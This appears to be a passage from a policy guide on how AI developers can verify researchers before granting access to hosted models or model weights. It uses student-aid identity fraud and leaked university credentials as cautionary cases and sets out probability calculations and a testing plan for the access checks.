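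Even with better technology, identity checks will also not detect a real person who uses their own name but acts for someone else. The Chancellor's Office describes "straw students", real people whom a ringleader recruits to enrol in return for a share of the money. Some use their own names and would pass a properly conducted passport check.

### Issuers that give out accounts too early

Many state community colleges issue an email address as soon as someone applies, according to Career Education Review, a publication for the college sector. They do this to keep in touch with prospective students, but an official of North Carolina's system said that fraudulent applicants there mainly wanted the address. Security experts told Fortune (2025) that a .edu address gives a fraudster "a veneer of legitimacy".

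A developer that tests only for a college email address depends on the least careful college that can issue one. The developer should ask each issuer when in admissions or hiring a person receives an account, and what the issuer has checked by then. If an issuer checks staff well but students poorly, the developer can accept its statements about staff and reject those about students.

A careful issuer can also lose control of its records. UT Austin's *ShinyHunters targets Oracle PeopleSoft at 100-plus universities and colleges* (2026) describes a campaign against Oracle's PeopleSoft software, which many universities use for their records. A flaw in the software allowed an intruder to take over the whole system, and Oracle issued an emergency fix in June. The University of Nottingham confirmed that intruders had accessed a significant amount of data in its student record system.

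After such a notice, a developer should stop approving downloads based on that university's statements until the university has checked its records for changes, even though access to the records does not prove that anyone altered them. The developer should also review approvals made since the intrusion likely began. Researchers with urgent work could use the hosted model while they wait, if the developer has confirmed who they are in another way.

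An institution may exist mainly to vouch for people who should not have access. Feldman and colleagues concede that well-resourced states could set up front institutions, but note that banks have found ways to detect customers who hide behind complicated ownership. A developer can look beyond a new institute's website and ask who owns and funds it, without assuming that every new institute is a front.

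### Real accounts in the wrong hands

Stolen university passwords are common. Jisc's *Threat intelligence reveals increase in compromised credentials on the dark web* (2026) reports more than 144,000 username and password pairs for UK education and research identities in the year to June 2026, with monthly totals ranging from 3,500 to 26,300. In Times Higher Education's *Tens of thousands of university account logins found on dark web* (2026), a Jisc manager blamed part of the problem on malware on students' own computers, which universities do not manage. Jisc alerts the institutions whose accounts it finds.

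US universities had the same problem by 2021. The FBI's *Compromised US Academic Credentials Identified Across Various Public and Dark Web Forums* (2022) reports that over 36,000 email and password pairs for .edu accounts, some possibly duplicates, surfaced in May 2021. None of these counts measures how many accounts a thief could enter, because some passwords are old and some accounts require a second proof of identity.

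Multi-factor login helps, but some forms are weaker than others. SC Media's *Phishing attack targets 18 US universities, bypassing MFA* describes a campaign from April to November 2025 in which attackers stole login sessions even where the university required a second factor. The FBI recommends phishing-resistant methods. A hardware security key, for example, responds only to the genuine site's address, so a fake login page gets nothing useful from it.

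The developer cannot choose how each university runs its login, but it can register the researcher's own hardware key when it checks her identity and require that key for every download. Someone who stole her university session would still lack the key. This is one purpose of the personal confirmation in the worked policy.

Using the university's login also leaves the developer with fewer passwords that could leak. When an intruder gained access to an outside company's careers platform in May 2026, names and email addresses leaked, but encrypted passwords leaked only for users who did not sign in through the university, according to the University of Oxford's *CareerConnect secured and safe to use following data security incident* (2026).

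Model repositories have a similar weakness. Researchers often download models with a script that contains an access token, a string that stands in for a login. If a researcher publishes the script without removing the token, a stranger can download the model under her approval, and the log will show her name. The LLaMA download link reportedly also worked for anyone who had it. A developer can limit each token to one model and a few hours, tie it to a key on the researcher's device, and search public code for tokens it issued and cancel any it finds.

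Unusual locations can reveal a borrowed account or identity. CalMatters reports that staff at San Diego's community colleges once held a video call with an applicant whose face matched a valid-looking ID, but became suspicious because the connection seemed to come from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. Honest researchers also travel and use software that hides their location, so an unusual location justifies asking the requester about it but isn't enough to refuse access.

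People whose identities are stolen often find out late. ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) describes a man in Wisconsin who learned from an investigator that someone had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name. A developer can shorten this delay by notifying each approved researcher at an address it found independently, then waiting a day or two before releasing the weights. This gives a researcher who never applied a chance to say so before the release.

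### Outdated facts and careless exemptions

An outdated attribute was true when the university issued it, so the record doesn't look false. The delays calculated in the previous section are one cause of this problem. Another is that developers may have no procedure for handling warning signs that arrive after approval. Federal Student Aid advises colleges to send discrepancies found later to a review queue that can stop further payments. Similarly, if an email to an approved researcher bounces, a developer could block her from new downloads until someone has called her department.

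Attribute checks can fail because of faulty rules, even when every record is current. Burke and Willis (2026) reported for the news site EdSource that some fraudsters in California pretended to be homeless or under 18 to avoid verification. The exemptions were meant for people who might struggle to produce documents, but applicants could get one by making a claim that was itself hard to verify.

An AI developer might make the same mistake while trying to be fair. Suppose its rule is "require confirmation from an institution, unless the requester is an independent researcher". Anyone without an affiliation could then claim to be independent. Ferguson and colleagues offer minors other routes, such as data from trusted organisations or a visit in person with a parent. The developer can likewise accept confirmation from a sponsor or funder instead of an employer. Every route then requires positive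 evidence, which also protects the rule against attribute hiding.

### Truthful requesters with harmful plans

A real scientist can pass every check and still plan to misuse the model. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such a scientist could do legitimate work while slowly collecting knowledge for a harmful purpose, and that "no access control system fully solves the insider threat problem".

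With hosted access, the developer can compare a user's activity with their stated purpose. In one example, a vaccine researcher triggers an alert by generating sequences that resemble influenza proteins, but a reviewer sees that this fits her stated purpose and lets her continue. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. A careful person could choose a cover story that fits their intended use, so such comparisons mostly catch people who planned badly or changed their plans.

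None of this works after a download. The developer can still give colleagues a safe way to report concerns. According to court records cited by ABC News, the authorities learned of one defendant in the student aid cases when his roommate, who had allegedly been asked to join the scheme, reported him. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. A colleague can notice a plan that isn't recorded in any database. But colleagues also have grudges, so a report should start an inquiry instead of automatically ending someone's access.

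### Two checks on one mailbox

Two checks that depend on the same mailbox provide little more assurance than one, and even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit of the second check. At level 2 of Carter and Butchello's list, for example, one message to one account can satisfy both the email check and the affiliation check.

To see the effect, take 1,000 impostors and two checks that each let 100 of them through. If the checks fail independently, ten impostors pass both. Now suppose that 80 of the 1,000 control the mailbox and therefore pass both checks for certain. The other 920 have about a 2.2 per cent chance of passing each check. With *c* as the share who control the mailbox and *q* as the chance for everyone else:

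share who pass both = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*² = 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08

About 80 impostors get through. The second check has reduced the number from 100 to 80, when the developer expected ten.

Checks can share dependencies other than a mailbox. For each check, the developer should list what a correct result depends on.

| Check | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Emailed code | University mailbox |
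| University login | University account, often with the same password as the mailbox |
| ORCID login | ORCID password, which the mailbox may be able to reset |
| Staff page | University personnel records, or whoever edits the page |
| Written confirmation from the personnel office | University personnel records |
| Passport with live face comparison | Passport issuer and the checking software |
| Call to the funder | The funder's records and a telephone number found independently |

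The checks in the first three rows depend on the same mailbox or password. The staff page and the written confirmation may draw on the same personnel database, so if nobody has recorded that the requester left, both will be wrong. A passport check plus a call to the funder guards against more kinds of failure than five checks that all rely on the university.

More documents do not necessarily help either. One university in Federal Student Aid's examples may ask for a photo ID, a live self-portrait, a notarised form, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. Together these are strong evidence of who the applicant is, but almost no evidence of whether the applicant intends to study or is a straw student.

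### What a refusal proves

If few applicants intend harm, most of the people refused by even a fairly accurate check will be innocent. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 applicants intend harm, and that a check stops 80 per cent of them but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of everyone else. It would refuse 515 people, of whom 499 were innocent.

| | Intend harm | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16 | 499 | 515 |
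| Admitted | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 16 of the 515 refusals are correct, or about 3 per cent. In general, if *b* is the share of applicants who intend harm, *s* the share of them whom the check stops, and *f* the share of legitimate applicants whom it refuses:

share of refusals that are correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *b*, the base rate. If *b* were 34 per cent, the share of applications that were suspect in California in spring 2025, the same check would stop 2,720 fraudsters and refuse 330 honest students, so 89 per cent of its refusals would be correct. A vendor could truthfully report that figure from a college, but the developer, with a much lower base rate, could buy the product and find that it was wrong about nearly everyone it refused.

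A refusal is therefore weak evidence against a person. If the developer put all 515 refused applicants on a shared exclusion list, about 97 per cent of the entries would be mistakes. Applicants should be listed only after a person has reviewed the case and found misconduct or deception.

Reviewing refusals a second time can correct most of the wrong ones, but it also lets in a few more harmful people. Suppose reviewers overturn 90 per cent of the wrong refusals and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The table compares this with requiring everyone to pass a second, independent check that is as accurate as the first.

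| Procedure | Harmful people admitted, on average | Legitimate people refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 4 | 499 |
| One check, then a review of every refusal | 5.6 | 50 |
| Two independent checks, both required | 0.8 | 973 |
| Two checks that always give the same answer | 4 | 499 |

Reviewing 515 refusals at half an hour each takes about 260 hours. This seems well worth it for a hosted model, because the reviews restore access to 449 legitimate researchers and monitoring may still catch some of the additional harmful users who get in.

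For a dangerous model's weights, the four people in the first row matter more than the 499, because each has a copy that the developer cannot recall. The check would have to stop more than 95 per cent of the 20 to bring the average number who get through below one, and more than 99.5 per cent to bring it below 0.1. Adding enough checks to reach that rate would shut out a large share of honest researchers, and it would work only if the checks were independent.

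Reducing the number of eligible people may keep out more harmful people. If only 100 people have a project that needs the weights, and they are no more likely to intend harm than the original 10,000, the same check admits 0.04 harmful people on average. The real figure could be higher, because people who want to cause harm may try harder than others to be among the 100. The developer can offer the rest hosted access.

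Repeated applications increase the risk of admitting impostors. If each of the 20 impostors could apply three times, with a fresh 20 per cent chance each time, about ten would get in. The developer should link each person's applications and judge the whole file each time. This lets an honest applicant add a missing document without letting an impostor keep reapplying in the hope of a less attentive reviewer.

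### What the published figures measure

The figures of 80 and 5 per cent are invented, and so is the number of applicants who intend harm. The student aid figures cannot replace them because they mostly count cases that colleges and investigators noticed. CalMatters points out that colleges cannot identify a fraud that succeeds completely.

Fraud counts need careful interpretation. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) puts the share of fraudulent applications to California's community colleges at 31.4 per cent in 2024, while CalMatters puts it at about 25 per cent in January 2024. Both may be right, since the rate was rising. ABC News reports that the FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million in stolen money. That is about $157 per account, so most of the accounts probably never received a payment, and their number is a poor measure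 of how often the later checks failed.

Estimates of prevented losses are even less reliable, because someone has to guess how much each blocked applicant would have taken. The federal government said it had stopped more than $171 million of fraud in California. Kiran Kodithala, whose company sells detection software to the state's colleges, told CalMatters that there was "no basis for those numbers" and estimated that his product had saved over $34 million. He has a commercial interest, and not every college uses the product, but the two figures show how widely such estimates can differ.

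The U.S. Department of Education's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement* (2026) credits a screening system launched in April with keeping more than $100 million from fraudsters. An earlier release from the department reports that checks flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in their first week, in June 2025. Neither figure shows how many of the people flagged were real students.

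The scope of an audit by the California State Auditor includes whether the anti-fraud tools could keep out legitimate students and how those students can prove who they are. Feldman and colleagues say that alert thresholds for biological AI tools still need tuning against real data. A developer will therefore have to measure how well its own checks work.

### A test plan

The frequencies below are suggestions for a developer with a few hundred approved researchers.

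| Test | What the developer does | How often | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy test cases | Runs invented requests whose correct answers it knows | Before every policy change | Wrong permits and wrong denials |
| Authorised trial applications | Has testers apply with false or incomplete evidence | Twice a year | Share of false applications that each check stops |
| Sampled re-verification | Checks a random group of approved researchers again, by a different route | Every three months | Share of approvals that rest on a false or outdated fact |
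| Time-to-revoke drill | Asks a partner university to end a test account's status | Twice a year | Time until new requests fail and open sessions close |
| Log review | Matches every file transfer to a permit and a confirmation | Every week | Transfers without a permit; tokens in use on two networks |
| Refusal rates | Compares refusals and successful appeals by region and type of institution | Every three months | Groups that the checks exclude unusually often |

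**Policy test cases** can start with the six requests in the section on writing the policy. The developer then adds a case for each likely mistake, such as a record from the wrong issuer, a project that ended yesterday, a database that does not respond, or a requester who claims an exemption. Some cases must end in a permit, because otherwise a system that denies everyone would pass. The developer should also add a case for each real error discovered.

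**Trial applications** need written authorisation from the developer's management and the consent of any university or person whose name the testers use. The download should be a harmless file, so that a successful tester does not create another copy of the weights. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when they will take place.

For trial applications, staff should complete every check even after one has failed. If they stop at the first failure, they won't learn whether the next check would have caught the same person. The developer can then compare the share of testers who pass both of two checks with the share it would expect if the checks were independent. If 10 of 100 testers pass each check, about one should pass both if the checks are independent. If eight pass both, the checks probably depend on the same thing.

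Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 false applications, the best estimate of the share they stop is 80 per cent, but the true rate could reasonably be from 67 to 89 per cent. At those rates, reviewers would admit between two and seven of the 20 harmful people in the example. The estimate also covers only the kinds of deception the testers thought of.

The developer should re-verify a random sample of approved requesters, since checking only people who seem suspicious would reveal little about the rest. Each check should use evidence that was not used in the original approval. If a university login supported the application, for example, an employee might call the department. When a sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by the sample size. If the developer rechecks 60 of 500 approvals and finds no errors, up to 5 per cent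 of the 500, or 25 people, could still have a false or outdated attribute.

In a **time-to-revoke drill**, the developer compares the measured delay in revoking access with the delay it calculated. If the calculation gave three days and the test account still works on day nine, some part of the system is using an outdated answer. Downloaded weights need a different drill, in which staff receive the name of a model version and have to list everyone who holds a copy, with current contact details. If this takes a week, a real leak investigation would start a week late.

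**Log review** should match transfers against permits. A transfer without a permit suggests that someone has found a way around the enforcement point. A permit without a transfer is usually harmless, but several in a row may mean that honest researchers cannot get the download to work. Someone who does not run the system should do the review, because administrators could overlook their own mistakes.

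Refusal rates are hard to interpret when groups are small. Suppose the developer refuses 15 of 300 applicants from Europe and North America (5 per cent) and 6 of 40 from East Africa (15 per cent). If the true rate were 5 per cent for both groups, six or more refusals among 40 people would happen only about once in 70 times. The developer should then find out which condition the six failed. If all six lacked a university login, the check is measuring membership of a network more than trustworthiness. Successful appeals can also point to wrongful refusals, but they leave out people who never appeal.

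Before running the tests, the developer should decide how it will respond to bad results, while nobody is under pressure to meet a release date. For a level 4 model, one trial application that reaches the harmless file could be enough to halt all downloads until staff have found and fixed the cause. For a hosted level 2 model, the same result might only require a change to the form.
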